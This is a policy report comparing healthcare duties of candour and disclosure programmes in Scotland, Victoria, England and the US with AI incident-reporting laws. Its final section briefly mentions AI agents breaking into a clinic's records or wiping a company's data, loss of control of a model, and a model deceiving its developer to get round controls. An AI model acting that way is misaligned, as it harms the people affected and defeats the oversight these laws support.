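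Reviewers decided that the care had met the accepted standard in about three-quarters of cases, and that medical care hadn't caused the injury in about a third. As in New York, most of the work was explaining harm that was nobody's fault. Only 9% of cases qualified for compensation. In another 181 cases, hospitals waived bills or made small gestures such as meal vouchers.

Only 5% of the events led to claims or lawsuits, although 60 patients (6%) had said they would sue. Either the 5% excludes these patients or some of them changed their minds. When the programme paid compensation, the median payment was $75,000. Mello compared this with a national median of about $225,000 in lawsuits that patients won. But people rarely take a small injury all the way through court, and much of the gap may exist because those lawsuits involved more serious injuries.

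The 2018 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues is the stronger test of costs. It compared four hospitals that had adopted a programme with similar hospitals that hadn't. *Effects of a communication-and-resolution program on hospitals' malpractice claims and costs* (2018), a summary on AHRQ's patient safety site PSNet, reports positive or neutral effects on every measure, including new claims, paid claims and total liability costs. PSNet considered the study the most robust analysis so far because earlier studies had no comparison group. The result should reassure hospitals that fear the financial consequences of honesty, but some measures didn't improve, so they have little reason to expect large savings.

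The two studies provide much less evidence on whether patients were told the truth. In the 2017 study, Mello and her colleagues found that the hospitals followed the protocol well, but the summary gives no disclosure rate. The outcomes that PSNet reports from the 2018 study all concern claims and costs. Claims are a poor measure of disclosure because they might fall if patients were satisfied with an honest explanation or if they never learned that they had a case.

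The closest Massachusetts figure for disclosure comes from Woodward. He said that by April 2015 the alliance had screened 856 cases, that the care was appropriate in about three-quarters of them (roughly 640), and that the hospitals had closed 615 of these after full-disclosure meetings with patients. If those numbers are right, the rate is high, at around 96%, but they come from an advocate of the programme and leave out the cases in which the hospital had something to admit.

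### Adoption and patients' experience since 2025

Recent writers are less confident than the early results might suggest. In a supportive editorial, *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) observe that hospitals widely endorse the principles but few have reliable processes. They don't estimate how many hospitals run a programme.

One problem is that nobody has agreed on what to measure. *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* (2025), from a working group of organisations that run programmes, calls for standard measures, with patients' own experience and outcomes among the top priorities. It also reports a fear among clinicians and organisations that measurement could increase their legal risk or hurt their reputation.

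Without such measures, a hospital can say it has a programme after little more than a training day. In the University of Texas project, six institutions received training that participants called excellent, but AHRQ found that one session wasn't enough, and the hospitals failed to set up programmes on their own. The attitude score for disclosing serious errors rose from 53% to 70% between two surveys of clinical faculty, but only 10% of the 5,000 doctors invited answered the first survey and 24% the second. The share who believed disclosure would damage trust didn't change.

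The biggest gap in the evidence is still patients' accounts. The New York researchers surveyed clinicians, and the Texas interviews were mostly with people treated elsewhere. American researchers do not seem to have asked a representative group of harmed patients, at hospitals with and without a programme, whether anyone told them about the harm.

### Whether the volunteers were already more open

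Hospitals that volunteer may be the ones whose leaders already believed in disclosure. If so, those leaders might have achieved the same good results at Michigan or in New York without a formal programme, and the results would be a poor guide to what happens elsewhere.

There is good evidence that many doctors and hospitals don't volunteer to discuss injuries with patients. Oregon passed a law in 2013 that lets either side request a confidential conversation after an injury, which goes ahead if both agree. In 2014, its first year, there were 29 requests, none of them from an individual doctor. Patients made 21, and the doctors and hospitals involved declined 12 of those. The figures are old and few people had heard of the scheme, but the refusals still matter because whoever declined knew that a patient wanted to talk.

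Before-and-after studies answer part of the objection. The Illinois hospital may always have been unusually open, but that can't explain why its incident reports rose sevenfold. A new chief executive who encouraged reporting and started the programme at the same time could explain the rise, though. Financial trouble could also distort the results on costs. The hospital's insurance fund had a large deficit, and claims often fall after several bad years even if a hospital changes nothing.

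The comparison hospitals in the 2018 study help more, because changes in the law or in the general level of claims would affect both groups. But while researchers can match hospitals on measurable features such as size, they can hardly match them on how honest their managers are.

A rollout across a whole health system is a better test, because head office decides for every hospital, including those that would not have volunteered. MedStar came close to this with its ten hospitals. Illinois also tried to take Seven Pillars to ten community hospitals, but these were keen to take part. Their busy risk managers had no extra staff or money for the work, and some hospitals sent only a few months of claims data. AHRQ could not report results from any of them. Reluctant hospitals would probably need more help than these keen ones received.

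The objection therefore weakens the findings on costs only to a limited extent. Hospitals that chose to disclose did not generally pay more as a result, and a hospital considering the same choice can learn from them. It is a much stronger objection to any claim that programmes increase disclosure, because nobody has measured disclosure at comparable hospitals without a programme.

### What state laws require and protect

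Most states have tried to make disclosure safer for doctors without requiring it. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Clinical Outcomes, Disclosing Unanticipated (Position Paper)* reports that more than 39 had passed apology laws by 2023. Most of these laws, like Scotland's, protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. The paper also cites evidence that this partial protection may increase total malpractice payments, perhaps because an apology alerts patients to a possible claim without giving them the full explanation that might have satisfied them.

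Utah's Medical Candor Act of 2022 protects much more. A clinician or hospital can invite a harmed patient to a structured discussion, with lawyers present, and everything in it is confidential and privileged. The patient can still sue. Colorado, Georgia and Iowa have similar laws. This protection removes a fear that held back the New York hospitals. But the process is voluntary, so a patient whose hospital never offers it gains nothing. The explanation may also be incomplete, because the Act restricts what participants can share about colleagues who don't take part. If the hospital takes part but the surgeon refuses, the patient may hear little about the operation.

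Pennsylvania instead requires hospitals to tell patients in writing about serious events. Under its Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error Act of 2002, they must do so within seven days of the event or of discovering it. A serious event either results in death, or compromises the patient's safety and causes an unanticipated injury needing additional care. The letter is not an admission of liability. A few other states also have mandates, including Florida, where the hospital must tell the patient in person.

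Pennsylvania's duty is older and narrower than any of the British or Australian ones. A hospital can comply by sending a letter, without apologising, meeting the patient or involving them in the review. The man with the broken wrist should get a letter by 13 July, a week after the radiologist found the fracture, if the hospital agrees that the operation was an unanticipated injury from his care and not just a consequence of his fall.

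No published study or official figure seems to show how many Pennsylvania patients receive their letters or whether they understand them, so the Act is evidence only that a state can require written notice. Hospitals must also report serious events to the authorities, so a state inspector could sample those reports and ask for the matching letters. This would miss events that hospitals never reported, but it would give the first disclosure rate from an American mandate.

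### Medicare's safety score

Patients have had no easy way to tell which hospitals run a programme, and hospitals often keep individual cases confidential. Of 124 settlement agreements in the University of Texas system, 89% included nondisclosure terms. The AAFP warns that compensation programmes may hide data on errors and reduce the pressure to fix their causes.

The federal government has taken a small step towards making hospitals' commitments public. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, requires most hospitals to complete a questionnaire called the Patient Safety Structural Measure, which has 25 statements in five domains. In the fourth, on accountability and transparency, hospitals attest whether they have an evidence-based communication-and-resolution programme and whether they track its performance with standard measures. The first attestations covered 2025 and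 were due by 18 May 2026.

Medicare won't publish the answers themselves, only a total score from 0 to 5, with one point for each domain, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Frequently Asked Questions For Patient Safety Structural Measure* (2026), a guide for hospitals. A hospital earns the point only if it answers yes to all five statements in the domain. A score of 5 therefore shows that the hospital claims to have a programme, but patients can't tell from any lower score. A hospital with an excellent programme gets no point for the fourth domain if it doesn't also work with a federally listed patient safety organisation, and a hospital with no programme can still score 4.

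Even a score of 5 is weak evidence of what patients experience, because the hospital assesses itself. Under CDC's *Patient Safety Structural Measure Protocol* (2026), it can answer yes if it did something at any time during the year, so a programme that began in December counts as much as one that ran all year. It can also define harm events itself and choose its own performance measures, which go to its board and not to the public. A low score carries no financial penalty, which removes one reason to exaggerate, but hospitals may still want to compare well with nearby hospitals.

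Benjamin and Gallagher welcome the measure as a signal from the country's largest buyer of health care. They are warier of legal mandates, which they think could lead to "check-the-box" programmes. The measure could also lead to such programmes, since Medicare only requires a ticked box.

The measure defines a serious safety event as one that the clinical team or the patient judges to be serious, which is more generous to patients than the rules in Scotland and Victoria. If the hospital confirms such an event, it should notify its executives and designated board members within three business days. But the definition applies only to this notice, and doesn't give the patient a right to an explanation.

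Medicare planned to publish the first scores in its October 2026 release, along with state and national counts of hospitals receiving each score (Quality Reporting Center, *Public Reporting Preview Help Guide*, 2026). By 29 October, Quality Reporting Center had not announced that the release was live. A delay would be normal, since the previous year's October data came out in late November (Quality Reporting Center, *Data Release Overview*, 2025).

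## Which design features go with more disclosure

The systems described so far differ in almost every feature that might affect disclosure. Scottish providers publish annual reports, Victorian hospitals work to deadlines and report to an agency, and American hospitals may hope to save money on lawsuits. Other systems could copy a feature that led hospitals to tell more patients about harm. The evidence is too thin to prove that any of these features does, but it is stronger for some than for others.

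### What would prove that a feature works

A convincing study would need an independent count of eligible events, for example from outside clinicians who read a random sample of patient records. It would also have to measure disclosure before and after the feature took effect, both at hospitals with the feature and at similar hospitals without it, in case disclosure was rising everywhere.

Without the independent count, the result can come out backwards. Take two hospitals of the same size:

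| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible events | 100 | 100 |
| Events the hospital recognises | 90 | 40 |
| Events it discloses to the patient | 80 | 38 |
| Published rate (disclosed ÷ recognised) | 89% | 95% |
| True disclosure rate (disclosed ÷ eligible) | 80% | 38% |

Suppose hospital A has to let outsiders audit the cases it rejects, and hospital B doesn't. A researcher who had only the published rates would conclude that audits lower disclosure by six percentage points, although A told more than twice as many patients. B could reach 100% without telling anyone else by reclassifying its two undisclosed events as known complications, which would leave 38 disclosures out of 38 events.

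Nobody seems to have run such a study on a candour law. Harrison, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Statutory Duty of Candour*, searched six databases and relevant websites for research on how the duty works in practice. They found 15 articles, 14 from the UK and one from Ireland. Twelve dealt with implementation, such as whether staff understood the threshold, and only one looked at outcomes for patients and carers. The team concluded that no study was large or broad enough to show whether the duty is effective. The Victorian studies of staff and patients came out later, but neither counted eligible events.

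A wider search found the same gap. Assame, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *How does law and policy support providers of NHS healthcare in England*, reviewed 121 laws, policies, commentaries and studies on how the English NHS responds to harm. They argue that an organisation's culture can outweigh the law, noting that half of the 36 topics they coded concerned culture. That count reflects what people write about, which may not be what makes hospitals disclose.

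Jurisdictions also tend to adopt several features at once. Between November 2022 and July 2023, Victoria introduced a compulsory written report, fixed deadlines, legal protection for reviews, a naming power and compliance returns. Any of these could have caused the improvement that followed.

The verdicts below therefore use four grades. A feature is "promising" if disclosure itself rose after it was introduced, and "plausible" if there is good reason to expect an effect but only indirect evidence of one. It is "untested" if nobody has used it enough to tell, and "doubtful" if the best evidence suggests little gain or some harm.

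### England's duty without published figures

English law doesn't require providers to publish how many incidents they disclosed, so the main national evidence on compliance is still opinion, more than a decade after the duty began. In April 2024 the Department of Health and Social Care asked patients, staff and organisations how well the duty was working, and received 261 responses. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement.

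| Statement | All | Health and care professionals | Patients and service users | Family members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the duty is clear and well understood | 40% | 45% | 34% | 35% |
| Providers comply correctly when an incident occurs | 23% | 39% | 4% | 0% |
| Providers categorise and record incidents correctly | 21% | 31% | 3% | 7% |
| Providers have adequate monitoring and senior accountability | 25% | 38% | 10% | 0% |
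| The CQC has regulated and enforced the duty adequately | 14% | 23% | 2% | 3% |

(The 14% is an average of the groups' answers, weighted by their size. The department's own table prints the same figure in the row for patients, apparently by mistake, because its text gives 2% for them.)

People chose whether to respond, and the department warns against generalising from their answers. The mix of respondents also affects the percentages. Overall, 23% said that providers comply correctly, but among professionals and organisations alone the figure was about 36%. Still, fewer than a third of the professionals thought that providers categorise incidents correctly, and they have no obvious reason to exaggerate their own sector's failings. One organisation wrote that staff very often get the category wrong until the patient safety team corrects it.

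In the Victorian survey, 66% of staff agreed that services comply correctly, compared with 39% of the English professionals who were given an almost identical statement. Victoria's returns and deadlines might explain some of that difference, but so might the samples. Nearly half of the Victorian respondents were managers, and many heard of the survey through the agency that runs the scheme. The English survey may have attracted people with a grievance, because it was part of a review that the government announced in its response to the Hillsborough disaster report.

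England also has a before-and-after study, though it measures openness in general. In *Openness in the NHS*, McCarthy, Dawson and Martin (2020) used national surveys of staff and patients from 2004 to 2017 to test whether trends changed after the Francis report of 2013. Staff rated how fairly and effectively their trust handled incident reports on a five-point scale. The average rose by 0.02 points a year before 2013 and by 0.06 a year afterwards. Hospital patients' sense of involvement in decisions also improved faster than before. In mental health services, though, the share of patients who said that staff listened carefully fell by 1.9 percentage points a year.

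None of the survey questions asked patients whether anyone had told them about a harmful incident. The study had no comparison group either, and its dividing line falls more than a year before the duty took effect. The mental health results are a further reason for caution. Mental health trusts came under the same law as hospitals, so if the duty caused the improvement in hospitals, something else must have outweighed it in mental health. (The statistical model fitted the mental health data poorly, so even that decline is uncertain.)

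The government's review of the duty still has no outcome. The department published the survey responses in November 2024, before a final response, because ministers were also considering the Hillsborough Law, the regulation of NHS managers and the recommendations of the Infected Blood Inquiry. The Public Service Ombudsman plans to publish the findings of the separate investigation in 2027.

### Published statistics

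Publication is supposed to work through reputation. A hospital that must publish its disclosure figures each year will want them to look good, and the easiest honest way to improve them is to tell more patients when something has gone wrong with their care. No study seems to have tested this for candour, but there is a good deal of research on publishing other safety data.

The most encouraging result comes from Ontario, which made hospitals publish their rates of *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads on wards. *Reduction in Clostridium difficile Infection Rates after Mandatory Hospital Public Reporting* projected the earlier rising trend forward and compared it with actual cases. In 2009, the first full year of publication, hospitals had 5,417 cases against a forecast of 7,327, and the estimated reduction was 26.7%. Rates were below forecast in teaching hospitals and in both large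 and small community hospitals. But a forecast is a weaker test than a comparison group, because a rising infection rate can fall for other reasons, such as the end of an outbreak.

Studies with stronger comparisons have found less benefit from public reporting. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, includes Linkin and colleagues' 2013 study of 137 American hospitals in 35 states. Hospitals in states that required them to publish infection data did no better on infection prevention or infection rates than hospitals in other states. The review also covers Ryan and colleagues' 2012 study of Hospital Compare, the website where Medicare publishes hospitals' results. Deaths from heart attack and pneumonia fell no faster than before, and deaths from heart failure fell by a modest 8%.

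Publication also encourages gaming. Roberts, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices*, studied American practices that could choose which results to submit to a Medicare payment scheme. Practices were more likely to submit patient-experience scores if they were already high. Making publication compulsory stopped practices from choosing, but patients' experience didn't improve.

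Surgeons can protect their published results by avoiding high-risk patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a survey of heart surgeons in New York, where the state publishes results for coronary bypass operations. The surgeons considered two patients at equally high risk, one needing a bypass and the other needing repair of a torn aorta, an operation with no published results. Sixty-six percent said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient.

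This kind of selection is a more serious problem for candour than for surgery. A surgeon who avoids a risky case has to turn away a patient, and colleagues may notice. A hospital can avoid a difficult disclosure just by classifying the event as a known complication, and the patient may never learn that anyone considered disclosing it. Fewer infections are clearly better, but a low count in a candour report is ambiguous, as the Scottish figures showed.

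It is therefore doubtful that publication increases disclosure if hospitals decide for themselves which events to count. But it still informs outsiders. Without Scotland's annual reports, they could not have seen how differently the boards classify pressure ulcers, or that NHS Highland's written apologies sometimes arrived more than a year late. Publishing the number of events that each hospital considered and rejected would make deliberate undercounting easier to detect.

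### Returns to an agency

If a hospital sends its figures to an agency instead of the public, it has less to fear from a high number. The agency can compare hospitals, ask about odd results and help those that struggle.

Some evidence on whether reluctant organisations report honestly comes from neonatal intensive care units in one country, where a national infection surveillance scheme began as voluntary and later became compulsory. *The step from a voluntary to a mandatory national nosocomial infection surveillance* found that units that joined only because they had to detected infections about as accurately as the volunteers and reduced their infection rates by as much. The study measured accuracy partly by sensitivity, which is the share of real infections that a unit records. No candour scheme has measured the equivalent, which is its recognition rate.

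The results stayed confidential, and only the head of each department received its data. The study therefore supports compulsory confidential reporting, but it can't show what would happen if the same units had to publish their results. Infections are also easier to define than a "moderate" injury caused by care rather than illness.

The best direct evidence comes from Victoria, where the share of sentinel events with completed disclosure rose from 35% to 70% in two years. Hospitals also notified fewer events in the second of those years, which may explain part, but not all, of the rise. These figures suggest that returns are promising for events a hospital has already recognised, although the compulsory written report may have contributed more to the rise.

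There is less reason to think that returns improve recognition. An agency can also discourage reporting if it treats a high count as a sign of danger. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety*, explain that English regulators used incident reports from hospitals to assess the hospitals' safety.

The agency can reduce the problem by checking returns against sources that the hospital doesn't control. The Thirlwall Inquiry examined the Countess of Chester Hospital, where the nurse Lucy Letby murdered seven babies. Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report*, a law firm's summary, says that staff left sudden deteriorations unrecorded and graded deaths too low, so the board lacked the information it needed. Yet the rise in deaths alone was enough to justify an investigation much earlier. Deaths are hard for a hospital to leave out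 of the statistics, even when it disputes that its care caused them.

Reading the records also works. The Sherwood Forest trust had rated a man's two days without an essential drug as low harm. When the ombudsman examined the trust, it found that the hospital had missed the same drug for him a month earlier, and that his family hadn't known. An agency that read even a small random sample of records would sometimes find incidents like this, and hospitals would know that it might find theirs.

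### Fixed deadlines

A deadline keeps staff from putting off a disclosure by giving them a date to plan for. This is consistent with what happened in Victoria, where families were far more likely to have the full report within six months once the law set a time limit.

The details are less favourable. The average Victorian review took far longer than its time limit, so most of the improvement happened without reviews being on time. Despite the 24-hour limit for the apology, the share of sentinel events in which disclosure had begun by the time of notification hardly changed.

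Deadlines also do little to reduce reluctance. One professional who answered the English survey said colleagues felt that starting the process amounted to declaring their own guilt, so they handed the task to one another until the deadline had passed. A missed deadline can help a manager notice the problem, but having a deadline doesn't make the conversation less frightening.

Deadlines may therefore help hospitals finish disclosures they have already accepted they must make. Nobody has separated the effect of deadlines from the other Victorian changes, for example by comparing hospitals before and after a deadline was shortened. Such a study should also count the events that hospitals decide the duty doesn't cover, because a shorter deadline gives a busy ward another reason to decide that.

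### Sanctions

On paper, England has the strongest sanctions of any system described here. The CQC can fine a provider, restrict its work, remove its registration or prosecute it without first issuing a warning notice. These powers are meant to encourage disclosure by making the consequences of hiding harm worse than those of disclosing it.

To deter failures to disclose, a penalty has to be both likely and large. The first prosecution ended in a fine of £1,600. If the CQC imposed a fine of that size for one in ten failures to disclose, which is surely far more often than it does, the average cost of a failure would be £160. That is less than the cost of the staff time a proper disclosure takes. Bad publicity might deter more than the fine, but many professionals and patients who answered the government's survey said they had little or no evidence of sanctions. Some added that the CQC might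 not publicise them.

The main argument against sanctions is that fear makes people hide mistakes. In *Factors contributing to under-reporting of patient safety incidents in Indonesia*, a hospital leader named punishment as a reason staff don't report. Officials from independent agencies in the same study wanted compulsory reporting and follow-up for hospitals that didn't report. These views are compatible, because the leader was worried about punishment for the mistake, while the officials wanted consequences for not reporting it. A law could in theory penalise only silence, as candour duties do, but frightened staff may still expect to be punished for the mistake.

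Pressure can also lead organisations to comply without being open. Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report* quotes the inquiry's finding that across the NHS the duty has become "a defensive mechanism rather than an involvement mechanism". At the Countess of Chester, parents learned from the press that the hospital was reviewing its rising number of deaths. Some respondents to the government's survey complained of template letters that met the legal requirement but showed no compassion.

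England may next test sanctions on individuals. Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations* announces plans for a scheme to bar senior NHS leaders who fail in their responsibilities. Losing a career is a much heavier threat than £1,600, and it might lead chief executives to check whether families know the truth, or make them more reluctant to classify an event as reportable. The effect of sanctions is untested for now, because no jurisdiction seems to have used them often enough for hospitals to expect them.

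### Financial incentives

Some patients in England sue to get an explanation, as do some in the US, where this motivated the American programmes. Assame and colleagues cite 2018 research by NHS Resolution, which found that people bring claims out of frustration when a hospital offers no transparent investigation or apology. Claims against the English NHS cost £2.8 billion in 2023/24, so even a small reduction would be worth having. But a self-insured American hospital keeps the whole saving when its honesty prevents a claim, while an English trust may not, because NHS Resolution indemnifies it.

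The strongest American evidence, the 2018 comparison of Massachusetts hospitals, is reassuring about costs but doesn't show that more patients learned the truth. A financial incentive could plausibly get answers for people who ask questions, but it probably won't help people who don't know there is anything to ask about, because staying silent with them costs the hospital less. A penalty for undisclosed harm that later came to light would help the second group, but only if somebody was looking for such harm.

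### Training and protection for staff

Most harm comes to light because a nurse, doctor or other member of staff speaks up. Training can help staff recognise an eligible event, and protection makes it safer for them to report it. Both have an advantage over deadlines and returns, which mostly take effect after someone has spoken up.

The most relevant figure is the nearly sevenfold rise in incident reports at the University of Illinois hospital, although the hospital changed several things at once and most incident reports concern minor events. Similarly, English staff's ratings of incident reporting rose faster after 2013. Those ratings cover whether trusts treat staff fairly after an error and whether anything changes as a result.

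Training by itself has weaker support. *Organizational Silence as a Mediator* reports a survey of 303 nurses, in which those trained in open disclosure viewed it more favourably, but nurses who already liked the idea may have been more willing to attend. Nurses who had experienced a safety incident viewed disclosure less favourably than those who hadn't, so attitudes learned in training may not last after a real incident. The study didn't measure whether anyone disclosed more. In Texas, one training session wasn't enough for hospitals to set up a programme on their own.

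English respondents still wanted more training, and 54% of them thought staff didn't know or understand the duty's requirements. Some professionals said they had tried to follow the process but senior managers hadn't supported them. For *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness*, Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods (2018) interviewed 51 people in charge of English openness policies, most of them senior leaders in health care organisations. The interviewees recognised that new procedures wouldn't be enough without a change of culture. This is a fair point but hard to act on, because "culture" is such a broad term.

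A hospital can protect staff from blame by promising not to discipline anyone for an honest error they report, and a law can keep apologies out of court. Combined with training that staff repeat and practise, such protection could plausibly raise recognition, and is probably the best available option for doing so. Whether legal protection adds much is less clear. The New York hospitals cited its absence, but no study seems to have followed the same hospitals before and after a state introduced it.

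### What patients know

A patient who knows about the duty can ask whether it applies, and can complain if the hospital says it doesn't. Patient awareness is the only feature that doesn't depend on the hospital to start the process.

The Victorian survey by Adams and colleagues suggests that patients could be a good source of reports. Of the 34 people who reported an adverse event, 21 had identified it themselves, and 27 of the 33 who said when they became aware of it had known within a week. A hospital that invited patients to report harm before they went home, and rang them a few days later, might hear about events that its staff had missed or decided not to log. Yet 61% of all respondents had never heard of the duty. In England, too, the government's survey found that some patients didn't know they could obtain documents or what to do if a hospital failed to respond.

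Well-informed families can still be denied disclosure. In June 2026 the ombudsman found that a 70-year-old woman with a curable lymphoma had died avoidably at Kettering General Hospital. Her daughter, who had worked in health care for 25 years, saw her mother deteriorating and kept asking questions, but staff told her that things weren't as bad as she thought. One clinician had privately noted that the patient's heart "could stop at any point", but nobody told the family or officially recorded the concern. Since the daughter's experience didn't get her a straight answer, a leaflet about the duty would probably not have helped unless she could also take the question to someone outside the hospital.

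Other patients, like the man with the missed wrist fracture, have no reason to ask. Informing patients is cheap and makes sense anyway, but its effect on disclosure is untested. It would be one of the easier features to test, because a health system could inform patients on some wards and not others, then compare how many patients raised concerns and how many of those concerns became confirmed events.

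### The verdicts compared

| Feature | How it might raise disclosure | Best evidence | Main evidence or argument against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | Hospitals want good figures | Ontario infections 26.7% below forecast | No gain in studies with stronger comparisons; hospitals can choose what to count | Doubtful alone; useful to outsiders |
| Returns to an agency | The agency compares hospitals and follows up | Completed disclosure in Victoria rose from 35% to 70% | Fewer notifications; other changes at the same time | Promising for recognised events |
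| Fixed deadlines | Disclosures can't drift | More Victorian families had the report within six months | Average review far over the limit; early disclosure barely changed | Plausible for finishing disclosures |
| Sanctions | Silence costs more than honesty | None that measures disclosure | Rare use; fear may discourage reporting | Untested |
| Financial incentives | Explanations prevent some lawsuits | Costs neutral or better in Massachusetts | Silence is cheaper when patients suspect nothing | Plausible for patients who ask; doubtful for others |
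| Staff training and protection | More staff recognise and report harm | Incident reports in Illinois rose nearly sevenfold | Mostly minor events; one training session isn't enough | Plausible, especially for recognition |
| Patients' knowledge of the duty | Patients can start the process | 21 of 34 Victorian respondents identified the incident themselves | Staff can dismiss questions; some harm is invisible to patients | Untested |

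## How AI incident reporting rules compare with candour duties

AI incident laws require developers to report incidents to a public authority. The three main ones are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None requires a developer to inform or apologise to anyone its system harmed. As of December 2026, only parts of these laws are in force.

### What the AI laws require

The AI Act contains two incident duties. The first, in Article 73, covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If one of these causes a serious incident, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. A serious incident is one that causes death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,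 or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted. Deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the system, must inform the provider and the authority immediately.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The duty to report incidents applies to the same systems, so it is presumably postponed too.

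Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. A voluntary code of practice adds fixed deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

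California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires developers of frontier models (the largest general-purpose models) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

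Few incidents are critical in this sense. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a risk is catastrophic only above fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 also covers stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) if someone is hurt. Only one category requires no injury or damage, and it covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

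New York's law is similar but requires faster reporting. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California define catastrophic risk identically. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* says the state attorney general will also be able to enforce some of the duties against large developers.

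### The duties side by side

| | Scotland | Victoria | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | April 2018 | November 2022 | General-purpose models: August 2025. High-risk systems: December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Trigger | Incident that led or could lead to death or listed harm, including extra treatment | Actual or likely harm that is moderate, severe, or psychological for 28 days or more | Death, serious harm, disrupted infrastructure or breach of rights | Death or injury in listed cases, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Close to California's |
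| Deadline | As soon as reasonably practicable | Apology within 24 hours of confirmation | High-risk: 2 to 15 days. General-purpose: without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Patient or representative | Patient or family; an agency also gets data | National authority or AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Must the affected person be told? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
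| Explanation or apology owed? | Both | Both | No apology; people can ask deployers to explain some decisions | Neither | Neither |
| Published | Yearly report by each provider | Statewide percentages | No routine publication of incidents | Anonymised yearly report to the Legislature and Governor | Yearly public report by the new office |
| Sanction | Supervising bodies can demand information | Minister can name a service after repeated serious failures | General-purpose: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. High-risk: national penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

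The figure for California's maximum penalty comes from Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The information about New York's yearly report comes from *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025), which describes the law before its final amendments.

The expected difference between the two kinds of law holds, with qualifications. Providers in Scotland and Victoria must inform public bodies as well as the patient. The AI Act gives people a right to ask a deployer how a high-risk system contributed to certain decisions about them, such as a refused benefit. This is closer to a candour duty than anything in the American laws, but the person has to ask for the explanation, and an incident doesn't trigger it.

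European and Australian privacy law also fills part of the gap, by requiring an organisation that loses control of personal data to tell the people concerned if the breach is serious enough. If an AI agent breaks into a clinic's records, the clinic may have to write to its patients, but it can do so only if it knows about the break-in, and SB 53 doesn't require the agent's developer to tell the clinic.

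In health care, the candour duty already covers some mistakes by AI. Suppose software had missed the fracture on the X-ray of the man with the broken wrist. A Scottish hospital would owe him the same account and apology as if a doctor had missed it, because what happened to the patient triggers the duty, regardless of who or what made the mistake. If an AI agent lost a customer's savings, the AI laws would give the customer no equivalent claim.

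There are good reasons to put authorities first. A developer may not know who was affected, especially if thousands of people used the system. A regulator can see patterns across companies and warn others before the same thing happens to them. And a public account of how an agent got past a security system could help someone repeat it. These are reasons to limit what developers publish, but they don't justify silence towards a victim the developer has identified. A short private notice to the victim would carry little risk of helping someone repeat the incident.

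The thresholds differ at least as much. In Scotland, a lost biopsy that leads to a second endoscopy is enough to trigger the duty. If an AI agent wiped a small company's records and put it out of business, California would not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the dangerous way the law describes.

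The contents of the reports differ too. California asks a developer for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to give a cause or say what it will change. A Victorian hospital must tell the patient the facts and what it has done to prevent a repeat.

### What California will publish

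From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The section doesn't explicitly require the office to publish the report, but reports to the Legislature are normally public. It also doesn't specify which figures to include, so the office could comply with a count of incidents or a general description.

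The report will resemble Victoria's statewide percentages more than Scotland's provider reports. CalMatters (2025) points out that anonymity will hide which models pose a threat. The office must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Readers can't get the individual incident reports through a records request, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law.

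Anonymity may not work well with so few developers. If the report describes a single incident that was in the news, readers will know which company it was, just as NHS Highland's masked counts were easy to recover. The threshold is also so high that the report may well contain no incidents. An empty report would be weak evidence that developers were careful, as a zero from one GP practice is.

Fisher Phillips notes that the attorney general must also start publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports by the same date. Because those reports come from employees, the summaries could give outsiders some check on what the companies chose to report. However, LawAI warns that SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation if they report a danger.

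### The Medicare portal case

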